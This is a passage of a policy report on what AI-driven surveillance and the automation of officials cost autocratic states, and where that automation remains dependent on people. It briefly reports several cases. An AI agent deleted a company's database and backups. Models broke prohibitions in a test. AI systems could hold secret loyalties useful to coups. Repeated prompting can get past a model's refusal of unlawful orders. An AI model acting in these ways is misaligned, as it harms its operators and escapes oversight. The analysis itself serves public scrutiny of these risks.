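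After tests showed bias against non-Dutch applicants, the developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the bias shrank. The city tried the system on real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. In that trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women too often, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

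Here the technology was too weak, perhaps because an application contains little evidence of whether the applicant is entitled to welfare. The rule was reasonable and the review worked, so the harm was small. A better model might have done somewhat better, but the city kept measuring this one, found that it was not good enough, and was willing to stop using it.

### Henan's red health codes

In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' deposits. In June, depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their pandemic health codes had turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus. The red codes barred them from trains and most public buildings.

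The city later admitted that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, many of whom had not come to Zhengzhou. It punished five officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian see the episode as evidence that the health code was a political tool rather than a neutral measure of safety. The officials needed only a list of depositors and permission to change the depositors' health code records.

Guards who checked health codes at stations still had to turn people away. A guard might have refused to stop a pensioner from asking for her savings, but he had no reason to let through someone who appeared to be infected. The red code hid the purpose of the order from the people who carried it out, so fewer of them could object to it. The tactic worked because guards and passengers believed that a red code meant a risk of infection, and each misuse that became public would weaken that belief.

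The codes delayed the protests but did not end them. On 10 July, hundreds of depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, and a large group of men, many in white shirts, charged the crowd and dragged people away. The next day, the authorities said they would begin repaying the smaller deposits.

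## What automation costs and who can afford it

Officials in Henan spent almost nothing to stop the depositors, because the health code system already existed. Watching a whole population is a much bigger job, and wages used to be its main expense. The estimates below of the cost of using AI to watch cameras, read messages and patrol a building could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They are still useful, because the costs of the three jobs differ by much more than that.

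### Watching 100 million cameras

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Models also convert pictures into tokens, and more detailed pictures usually take more tokens.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used token prices to estimate the cost of watching every surveillance camera in the United States, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay from March 2026. He assumed:

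- 100 million cameras;
- one frame from each camera every 10 seconds, day and night;
- 1,000 tokens per frame;
- $0.10 per million tokens, the price of a fairly good open-weight model that can interpret images.

Each camera supplies 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. Those frames amount to 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315. At that rate, 100 million cameras cost $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. China has more than 600 million cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), so watching them all this way would cost about $190 billion a year.

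If people watched the American cameras instead, each following 16 screens at once and working 1,800 hours a year, the job would take about 30 million of them, nearly a fifth of the country's workforce. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $1.1 trillion, about 35 times the AI bill. No government would pay that, so most cameras only record, and somebody looks at the footage if a crime is reported, which means AI would mostly do work that nobody does now.

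Patel's figure covers only the tokens that the model reads. If the model also wrote a 50-token note about each frame, at four times the price per token, the bill would rise by a fifth. The figure is also based on one frame every ten seconds. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in that time and could cross a camera's whole view between frames. Processing one frame a second would cost $315 billion.

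A sensible buyer would first use simple software to discard frames in which nothing has moved, and send only the rest to a language model. If that removed nine frames in ten, the original bill would fall to about $3 billion. Established systems can find known faces or number plates on ordinary processors, without a language model.

### Reading what 50 million people write

Text is far cheaper to process than video. If 50 million people each produced 13,000 tokens of text a day, reading all of it at the same price of $0.10 per million tokens would cost about $24 million a year for 237 trillion tokens, or 47 cents per person. Processing the video from one camera in Patel's calculation costs about as much as reading the text of 665 people.

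The assumption of 13,000 tokens is generous, since that is about 9,750 words, far more than most people write in a day. It is also not much less than they say. In the University of Arizona's *Are we talking less?*, the psychologist Matthias Mehl puts the average at about 12,700 spoken words a day, based on recordings of 2,200 people. Reading a transcript of everything that 50 million people said would cost about $31 million a year, though the state would also have to record and transcribe it. Many languages need more tokens per word than English, but even twice that cost would be a small item in a national budget.

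A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 39 minutes to read one citizen's daily text. Reading everyone's would take 6.6 million full-time staff, about one for every eight citizens. The Stasi had one for every 57, even counting its informers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that sifting through data on this scale used to require millions of human analysts. At $5 an hour, the 6.6 million readers would cost $59 billion, about 2,500 times as much as the model.

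A cheap model may also be good enough. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by an OpenAI researcher, argues that a government could automate much of the bureaucracy that spies on citizens using AI below a "Nobel laureate" level of intelligence.

These figures are for a model that reads each message once. An AI agent that investigated one person in depth would cost much more, because it would reread the growing record of its own work at every step. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a physics paper that used AI agents, reports that 97% of the tokens the agents read were repeats. Even with the usual discount for repeats, the agents' work would have cost about $18,000 at list prices. A state could spend that much on each of a few hundred prominent opponents,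 but not on everyone.

The state also has to obtain the messages. It can order a company such as WeChat's owner to hand them over, but the company can't provide readable messages if its app encrypts them so that only the sender and receiver can read them.

### A robot or a guard

*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) estimates what it would cost to run a humanoid robot that could replace a worker. The first row of the table adds up Todd's figures for January 2025. The middle row applies the same method to a small humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells for about $16,000. The last row uses the lower price Todd expects from mass production.

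| Robot | Price | Hardware, per hour | Maintenance, per hour | Electricity, per hour | AI, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical humanoid, January 2025 | $100,000 | $3.80 | $3.80 | $0.03 | $10.00 | about $18 |
| Unitree's small humanoid | $16,000 | $0.61 | $0.61 | $0.03 | $1.20 | about $2.50 |
| Mass-produced humanoid | $10,000 | $0.38 | $0.38 | $0.03 | close to zero | about $0.80 |

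All three rows assume that the robot works day and night for three years and that yearly maintenance costs a third of the robot's price. Todd's $10 for AI is the price of 180,000 tokens an hour from OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. In the middle row, that $10 falls threefold each year, the rate at which Todd expects algorithms to become more efficient. At Patel's token price, the same 180,000 tokens would cost less than two cents, but a model that cheap may not be able to control a robot.

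A robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how many hours it is assumed to work. The newsletter General Robots puts the full cost of running a commercial robot, including some human supervision, at $26,000 a year. That is about $3 an hour if the robot never stops, but $13 if it works 2,000 hours a year. *Disruptive economics of humanoid robots*, a paper from the think tank RethinkX that is optimistic about the technology, estimates $2 to $10 an hour over a life of 20,000 hours.

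Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five employees, who would cost $175,000 a year at $20 an hour. A $26,000 robot would be a bargain if it could do the guard's job. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and write that most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work. Most of the demand comes from research and marketing. Police robots can patrol and film but cannot make an arrest, so someone still has to be nearby.

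Suppose a site has five guards on duty at any time and replaces four of them with robots that cost $3 an hour each. If guards earn $20 an hour, the hourly cost falls from $100 to $32. The robots only patrol, under the remaining guard's supervision, so this works only if the four guards spent their time watching rather than intervening.

Todd's figure of $10,000 also depends on producing humanoids in huge numbers. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% each time output doubles, so a tenfold fall requires about 1,000 times the output, or some 10 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million a year is plausible by the end of 2030, but only if demand surges at the end of 2027 and suppliers expand very fast. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

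Four-legged robots are much further along. Manufacturers made about 81,000 in 2025, mainly for inspection, security and surveillance. The cheapest cost about $1,600, or 12 cents an hour for hardware and maintenance on Todd's assumptions. Such a robot is effectively a mobile camera, so a buyer should compare it with a few more fixed cameras as well as with a guard.

### How fast prices are falling

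The research group Epoch AI measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

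At that rate, Patel's camera bill would fall from $31.5 billion in March 2026 to $2.4 billion a year later and $190 million the year after that. The text bill would fall from $24 million to $140,000 over the same two years.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It cites an earlier study in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance fell about 30-fold in a year.

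The cost of a given level of performance also falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye found that it first drops at a rate of 75-fold a year, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate probably suits Patel's model better, because the model was already cheap and far behind the frontier. At that rate, the camera bill would still be about $1.4 billion after two years.

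None of the five tests involved video. A newer model can reduce the cost of solving a mathematics problem by taking fewer steps, but a camera still produces 8,640 frames a day, and the model has to process each one it receives. The cost of processing video falls only if tokens become cheaper or each frame needs fewer of them. Using fewer tokens may lose small details that matter in surveillance, such as a face at the far end of a platform.

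Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two further objections. One reader pointed out that AI companies are making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the price cuts. A state that budgeted for ever-cheaper AI could then end up paying more than it planned. Another argued that the price of a benchmark answer leaves out retries, checking and human approval, and expected the full cost of finished work to fall much more slowly. This fits the office tests described earlier, in which checking limited how much time a model could save.

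Hardware prices are falling more slowly than the price of AI. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI's price has fallen 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, which robots and drones need. Better models also do little to reduce the wages of the technicians who install cameras or the programmers who connect one ministry's database to another's.

### What the price of a model leaves out

The table gives a rough annual cost for one camera. Apart from Patel's estimate for the model, the prices are round numbers chosen to illustrate the proportions.

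| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | $500 to buy and install, lasts five years | $100 |
| Maintenance | a tenth of the purchase price each year | $50 |
| Network connection | $10 a month | $120 |
| Storage | 30 days of video at 2 megabits a second, 2 cents per gigabyte a month | $156 |
| AI model | Patel's estimate | $315 |
| Total | | $741 |

If the model became 13 times cheaper, its share would fall to $24, but the total would fall by only 39%, to $450. A second 13-fold price cut would save 5% of that $450.

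A government can avoid much of this cost by using cameras that other people have already paid for, as American police do when they search Flock's network. But many of Patel's 100 million existing cameras record to a recorder in a shop's back room, and someone would have to connect them. Cameras also break, as many of the older ones on the US-Mexico border have.

Keeping records accurate also costs money, and the price of an AI model doesn't cover it. Someone has to delete recovered cars from the lists that plate readers use, and outdated applications from the records behind passport gates. AI can help find contradictory entries, but an official may have to call someone to find out which one is right.

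Following up alerts may cost most of all. Suppose each of the 100 million cameras produces one false alert a day, which means the model is wrong about only one frame in 8,640. If dismissing each alert took two minutes, the state would need about 680,000 full-time operators. At $20 an hour they would cost $24 billion a year, ten times what the model would cost after one 13-fold price cut. If officers had to visit the scene, the cost would be far higher.

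American banks and other firms send about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If each report were 2,000 tokens long, a model at Patel's price could read them all for $800. But if each investigation took one person a day, investigating 1% of the reports would take about 180 people a year.

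Unread reports can still be useful, because immigration officers search that database about a million times a year. An officer who already has a name needs only the reports about that person, so the state can store every report and pay for follow-up only when it has a target.

The British railway police's trial of facial recognition also shows how little software costs compared with everything needed to deploy it. The trial cost about 64 pence per face scanned, while analysing a frame with Patel's model would cost about a hundredth of a cent.

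### Small models and scarce chips

A state that wants to avoid foreign AI companies can run an open-weight model on its own computers. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used test scores for more than 5,000 such models to measure how large a model had to be to reach a given score. For one fairly modest score, the required size fell about tenfold in a year. Many small models run on laptops and older chips that US export controls do not cover. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned models to do well on the tests, so a good score does not guarantee useful work.

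Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the overall gap between open-weight and frontier models reopened in 2025. However, sorting messages or describing a street does not require a frontier model.

The number of chips needed for each job can also be estimated. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters and performs two operations per parameter for each token, and that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Reading the text of 50 million people would take about 300 of these chips. Monitoring 100 million cameras at Patel's rate would take about 400,000 chips, and monitoring China's 600 million cameras would take about 2.4 million.

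Limits on chip sales therefore restrict some of these jobs much more than others. A government could probably get 300 chips, or a larger number of older ones, despite export controls, but it would struggle to get hundreds of thousands without anyone noticing. Puri, who is mostly sceptical of controls on computing power, accepts that they can limit mass surveillance because its harm grows with the scale of the surveillance.

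The richest countries could obtain even the larger numbers of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, five times what the American cameras would need. But demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a surveillance agency has to compete with companies for them. China has less computing capacity to spare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

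A shortage of chips would make it harder for China to have a general-purpose model describe everything that every camera sees. It would not stop China from matching faces and number plates, which takes much less computing.

### Can poorer states afford it?

Many governments already buy surveillance systems. In a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted at least 75 countries that used AI for surveillance, at least 50 of them supplied by Huawei. Chinese firms often offered cheap loans with their equipment, which helped them sell to countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda. Feldstein's count does not measure how well the technology worked or how often the police used it.

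Reuters reported in 2019 that Uganda's police had spent $126 million on a Huawei camera network. The country has about 46 million people, so at Patel's price the same money would pay for a model to process all their text for more than five years. For a state like this, the expensive part is installing and connecting the cameras, and a loan can spread that cost over many years.

Low wages change the cost comparison for some jobs but not others. The table uses the assumptions above to show the wage below which a person would cost less than the machine.

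| Job | A person is cheaper if the hourly wage is below |
|---|---|
| Reading messages | 0.2 cents |
| Watching 16 cameras, one frame every 10 seconds | 58 cents |
| Watching 16 cameras, one frame every second | $5.76 |
| Patrolling, with a robot that costs $3 an hour | $3 |

Language models are cheaper than human readers in every country, even where wages are lowest. The costs are closer for watching cameras. If the state wants to look at each camera every second, people in many poorer countries would still be cheaper than AI at March 2026 prices, though they might miss a lot.

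People are often cheaper than robots for physical work. The website Live in the Future, citing the consultancy Roland Berger, says that Chinese factory workers cost $4 to $6 an hour and that robots cost about the same. Replacing four of the five guards at the site described earlier cuts the hourly cost from $20 to $16 if guards earn $4 an hour, but raises it from $10 to $14 if they earn $2.

The guards can also do much more for the money. They can search a bag, calm an argument or hold a man until the police arrive, and they need no imported spare parts. A ruler who distrusts them might pay extra for machines that cannot refuse an order, but with the robots on sale today he would still need the guards to seize people.

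## The engineers, supervisors and suppliers who remain

A ruler who replaced every guard, clerk and censor with machines would still depend on some people. Engineers have to keep the software running, officials may have to review its decisions, and companies, often foreign, supply the models and chips. This group is tiny compared with the staff the machines replace, but a few people were enough to delay the operation in Seoul.

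| Who remains | What they could do | What would reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who maintain the system | Delay alerts, change what the system flags, resign | AI that can maintain software |
| Technicians who repair cameras and computers | Leave the equipment broken | Much more skilful robots |
| The company that runs the model | Forbid some uses, cut off access | An open-weight model |
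| Chipmakers and their governments | Stop selling | Stockpiles or domestic chips |
| Supervisors who review decisions | Overrule the software, talk to a journalist | Reviewing fewer cases |

### Watching officials or replacing them

Dictators have long had to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones. A general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup, so many dictators promote mediocre people, and their states are badly run as a result. Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue in *The AI Autocrat*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, that rulers can avoid this choice by using AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

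Russian television has tried replacing newsreaders with AI. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the RT network, has since said that some of its newsreaders are AI-generated. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026), a companion post to the essay, quotes her explanation that they need no salary and that the police won't search their homes. They also don't need a studio, where a protester could interrupt the broadcast. But a station that still employs editors has people who could change the script.

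AI can watch officials with much less capability than it needs to replace them. A system that replaces a licensing clerk has to do the whole job reliably, while one that watches the clerk only has to notice something unusual and tell a supervisor, who can sort out a false alarm with a phone call. It can miss many offences and still frighten people into obeying. The state also holds most of the records it needs about its own staff. By 2019 the Chinese province of Guizhou had a system that tracked every police officer's movements in real time. A similar system would have shown commanders in Seoul that Colonel Cho's men had stopped on the far side of a bridge, but it couldn't have made them cross.

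Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI lets politicians observe more by merging records that used to sit in separate systems, and illiberal leaders can now find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa wants the laws that protect civil servants updated to account for this.

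An article in Lawfare gives an example of what a state could lose. During Donald Trump's first term, a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to impeachment proceedings. Close monitoring might have discouraged that person from speaking up, and if software had done the job, there might have been nobody to make the disclosure.

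But disloyalty is harder to detect than theft. An embezzler may give himself away by buying an expensive car, but when an official quietly delays an order, the only evidence is a file that took three weeks, as many others do. A leader who doesn't mind punishing some loyal officials can act on such weak evidence anyway. The remaining officials may then work faster, or they may stop telling the leader anything unwelcome.

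### China's Zero Trust system

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies built a system called Zero Trust to find corrupt officials. As Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019), it could search more than 150 protected government databases. It mapped officials' relatives and friends and looked for signs such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract. If the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level, the system alerted the authorities. It could also retrieve satellite images to help investigators check whether an official had pocketed the money for a village road.

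Zero Trust did all this years before ChatGPT. It was poor at explaining why it flagged a case, so disciplinary officials checked its flags and made the final decisions. They had also spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns in old data to train it. It was assistance by this report's definition, and it got its results without being able to do an official's job.

Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. This total doesn't show that the system found more misconduct than ordinary investigators would have. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, and its total equals about 0.6% of the more than 1.4 million people disciplined nationwide over roughly the same period. However, these places were poor and isolated and may have had fewer officials than average. Chen gives no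 figure for false alarms.

By 2019 several local governments had switched it off, probably, Gunitsky thinks, because it worked too well for the liking of the bureaucrats it monitored. Chen's sources, mostly unnamed researchers on the project, support that explanation, and one said the designers had chosen remote places to avoid large-scale resistance. Some officials also questioned whether any law allowed a machine to read such sensitive databases. A disciplinary official in Jiangxi said nobody had wanted to hand over data, but officials usually complied "with a bit of pressure".

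The people under surveillance had some control over the data and over whether the system was shut down. Better AI would not remove that obstacle, but a determined central government might. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a newer campaign that uses tools such as the DeepSeek language models. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained a manager of state assets after AI flagged possible misconduct in several public tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. A local official said there were too many tenders for people to look at every project.

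### The digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection to the automated state is that it still needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain its AI systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. He therefore replaces many unreliable subordinates with a few whom he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and eventually sold the throne to the highest bidder.

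Engineers could influence what the ruler sees and whom the police arrest by changing which threats the software flags. They could also make a deal with a challenger. Gunitsky points out that to bring Nero down, his guards only had to abandon him for a rival. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler may rely on software to sort intercepted messages and camera feeds, and engineers who wanted him gone could delay its alerts by a few hours.

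Gunitsky's best evidence that rulers take this dependence seriously also comes from Russia. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, the government let them defer military service, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months later, the government gave IT workers full waivers. Gunitsky reasons that a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to keep them all.

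The concessions show that these workers had bargaining power. They are weaker evidence that the Kremlin feared sabotage, because Russia also needed programmers for its banks and phone networks. Unlike the Praetorian Guard, engineers have no weapons. They can cut off a ruler's information, but somebody else has to remove him. A few hundred engineers are also easier to pay well and watch closely than the Stasi's 91,000 staff, although a ruler who uses AI to watch them will need engineers for that system too.

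The engineers' power depends on the system. A program that matches tax returns with employers' reports may run for years with little attention, whereas a censorship model needs updating whenever a new joke spreads. When the IRS lost staff in 2025, its older software kept working, but some of its AI projects lost their support. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the US government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026. Most will probably need someone to look after them.

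A ruler with few staff is also easier to replace in one respect, because a challenger may need to win over only the people with access to the software. Everything below them will carry on as before.

### Can AI replace the engineers too?

Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. They are not yet, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, while people direct and review the work. Much of an engineer's job has therefore moved from assistance to supervised replacement, at least at those companies.

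AI models make individual engineers easier to replace. A newcomer can use a model to understand an unfamiliar program, so a ministry that dismisses an engineer may recover in days rather than months. The ministry can also use a model to review an engineer's changes and catch one that would delay an alert. A ruler who can't read code could get a second opinion in plain language, which weakens the claim that he can't judge the engineers' work.

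But someone has to set up the reviewing model and decide what it sees. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If the person who trained the reviewer is part of the plot, its approval is worthless. The engineers who remain may also have more power than before. If five people direct AI agents that do the work of a hundred, each can reach much more of the system.

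Getting rid of those five is much harder than getting rid of the first 95. Suppose a surveillance system needs one repair a day. If AI carries out each repair correctly 99% of the time, the chance of going a year without needing a person is below 3%. At 99.9% it is 69%, and at 99.99% it is 96%. The odds would be better if the AI corrected some of its own mistakes, but they could also be worse, because a bad repair can do more damage than the original fault. In April 2026, an AI agent at one company ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted the company's database and all its backups (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026, *AIs as Modern Genies*).

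More advanced models would matter for maintenance even if the system itself was simple. Working out why a message filter stopped may take hours of investigation in code that nobody has touched for years. A state could therefore read everyone's messages with a small open-weight model and still need one of the best models in the world to replace the engineers who maintain the system.

Even if AI did the work of police and officials, a person would have to tell it what the ruler wants and notice when it was doing something else. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue in *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at every kind of task, does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Technicians would also still have to replace broken cameras and failed chips, which better code cannot fix.

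### Suppliers that set conditions

Gunitsky notes that most autocracies cannot build frontier models and will have to rent them from abroad. The United Arab Emirates, which wants AI agents to run half of its federal government, is building a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI. OpenAI and Oracle, American companies subject to American law, will operate it.

Relying on a foreign AI company is riskier in some ways than relying on local engineers and safer in others. Foreigners usually have no local faction to bring to power, which is why Byzantine emperors hired guards from abroad. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by Erik Prince, the American founder of the security firm Blackwater, half a billion dollars to set up a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A foreign AI company is similarly unlikely to join a palace coup, but it may have its own rules about how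 customers use its models, and its home government can overrule it.

Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By March the company faced the possibility that the government would label it a "supply-chain risk", which can keep a company's products out of defence work. A supplier that refuses a government may therefore lose a lot of business.

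OpenAI had meanwhile signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who wrote the Windows on Theory post, described its terms, stressing that the views were his own. The contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of commercially available data about Americans, and the use of OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. It lets OpenAI run its own safeguards and have its own engineers on site. For the time being, OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and it promised to announce any change.

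The contract does not cover the FBI, ICE or the Department of Homeland Security, which do much of the policing and border control described earlier. A separate contract would have to set limits for them.

Barak cares less about the wording than about the safeguards. He argues that they don't have to be perfect to stop mass surveillance, because mass surveillance requires so many requests. In a programme that read a million messages, a filter that recognised only 1% of the requests would still raise 10,000 alerts. This argument holds as long as someone outside the programme receives the alerts. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, which makes it hard for them to police what their customers do. Barak acknowledges that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect in classified work.

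The companies' staff may have more power than the contracts. Forethought, a research group, suggests that AI researchers could jointly pledge not to work on certain uses. Their high salaries indicate how much their employers need them. That bargaining power will shrink if AI takes over more of their research, so they may not be able to refuse for long.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released its model Fable on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using the model, according to *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier, 2026). The order covered the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

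Anyone who had built a service on those models lost access to them for about 18 days. An office that handles a million benefit claims a year receives about 49,000 in that time. The office could probably switch to another model, but it would have to test the new one first, because an agent that works well with one model may make different mistakes with another.

The order showed that a government can cut off customers all over the world from the most capable models within days, without the agreement of the company that sells them. It was not aimed at autocrats, and it affected Americans as much as anyone, but a foreign ruler who had replaced half of his officials with these models would have struggled to get their work done.

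### Would the AI refuse?

If AI took over the work of officials, the AI itself could in principle refuse some orders. Barak gives the example of a US tax agency staffed entirely by AI, whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. He thinks current models are at or near the level needed to automate much of the agency's work. This seems optimistic for audits that involve hidden income, but harassment doesn't require a good audit. An investigation that finds nothing can still leave the target with months of worry and a large legal bill.

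Even a well-behaved AI agent might not realise that anything was wrong, because it would see only one tax return and one instruction to audit it. Barak writes that a human auditor goes home, reads the news and can understand the wider context.

Supervisors might not see the pattern either. Suppose an agency conducts 100,000 audits a year, 200 of them on government critics, and a supervisor reviews a random 1%. The supervisor will see about two critics among 1,000 files, and each file may contain a real discrepancy. If the auditors were human, dozens of people would work on those 200 cases, and some of them would recognise the names and talk to each other.

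One proposal, known as "law-following AI", is to train government AI to follow the law in addition to its instructions. Forethought supports the idea but notes that it is still unclear which laws the AI should follow, how it should decide whether an action is likely to break one, and when the requirement should apply. A more modest version would only forbid AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order. That line is also hard to draw, because a model that refuses too often would be useless to a legitimate government.

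Past scandals give an idea of how much the proposal could achieve. A law-following system might have refused to run Robodebt, which was unlawful, but would probably have carried out the Dutch childcare benefits policy, which judges upheld for years. At the airspace desk in Seoul, it would have had to work out from a vague flight request that the president was trying to shut down parliament. It could more simply have insisted on a stated purpose, as Colonel Kim did, though the person asking could have lied.

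There is little good evidence on how often current models would refuse an unlawful government order. Forethought considers existing ways of measuring a model's lawfulness insufficient. Every model broke some prohibitions in the customer-records test described earlier, but that test is a poor guide. Its prohibitions were part of the task, whereas an unlawful order usually looks like a normal one.

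An AI's refusal is also easier to get around than a person's. Colonel Kim gave the same answer three times. But suppose a model refuses an unlawful order nine times out of ten, with each attempt independent. If someone gave it the order 20 times, there would be an 88% chance that it would comply at least once. A commander who asks 20 officers also creates 20 witnesses, whereas a model reports the orders only if its operators have set it up to do so.

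Forethought proposes that the United States log all government use of AI, treat the logs as federal records, and automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. Software creates such records as it works, so in principle outsiders could audit an AI workforce much more thoroughly than a human one. In a country with independent courts, this could make some abuses harder to hide. A dictator would have no reason to set up reporting to outsiders, and would want the logs only for watching his own engineers.

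### What open weights change

A supplier can refuse to help a state only while it controls the model. If the state rents the model over the internet, the supplier can block requests, change its rules or close the account. It can do none of this once the state has downloaded an open-weight model. The state can also train that model to refuse less, so even a model built to follow the law can't be relied on to do so against the state's wishes.

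Export orders also become much less effective. A government can stop a company from offering its next model abroad, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. It can still limit the supply of chips.

However, a state that runs its own model depends more on its own engineers. A company that rents out a model also maintains and upgrades it, while a ministry with an open-weight model must do this itself or hire a local firm. The ruler would no longer have to worry about a decision in Washington, but he would have more to fear from the few people in the capital who know how the system works.

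## Does replacing enforcers and officials require frontier AI?

A government that relies on downloaded models has to do without the best AI in the world, because the companies that build the best models don't publish them. How much it loses depends on how demanding the work of enforcers and officials really is. The argument that this work does not require frontier AI has four premises:

1. The task and the population determine how well a system has to perform, so the bar does not rise when a foreign state builds a better model.
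2. Models that clear the bar are available outside the leading laboratories.
3. If a model is capable but inconsistent, the state can buy consistency with narrow design, repetition and review.
4. The people it governs cannot raise the bar much.

The argument is strong for routine desk work and weaker wherever someone is trying to beat the system.

### Does foreign progress raise the bar?

Software that renews parking permits needs only absolute capability. If it renews them correctly in 2026, it will still do so in 2028, however much frontier models improve. The same is true of software that reads payslips, compares travellers' faces with the photos on their passport chips or calculates tax bills. A chess program, by contrast, needs relative capability, because one that beats every rival this year may lose to them next year.

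The required level of AI capability can change for domestic reasons, such as when parliament creates a benefit with complicated rules. Foreign progress can also raise it indirectly, because voters may stop tolerating errors they used to accept if people in a neighbouring country get a correct decision within a minute. A dictator can ignore that pressure, but a foreign intelligence service with a better model may break into his registers, and his own citizens may use foreign models against the state. The first premise is right about the work itself, but it leaves out protecting the computers that do it.

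### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete half of the time.

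Two other comparisons cover hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, wrote *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Comparison | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 3 |
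| | Ergo, from Amazon | 6 |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best available | 4 |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | The best available | 4.4 |
| Hacking tests (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking tests, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

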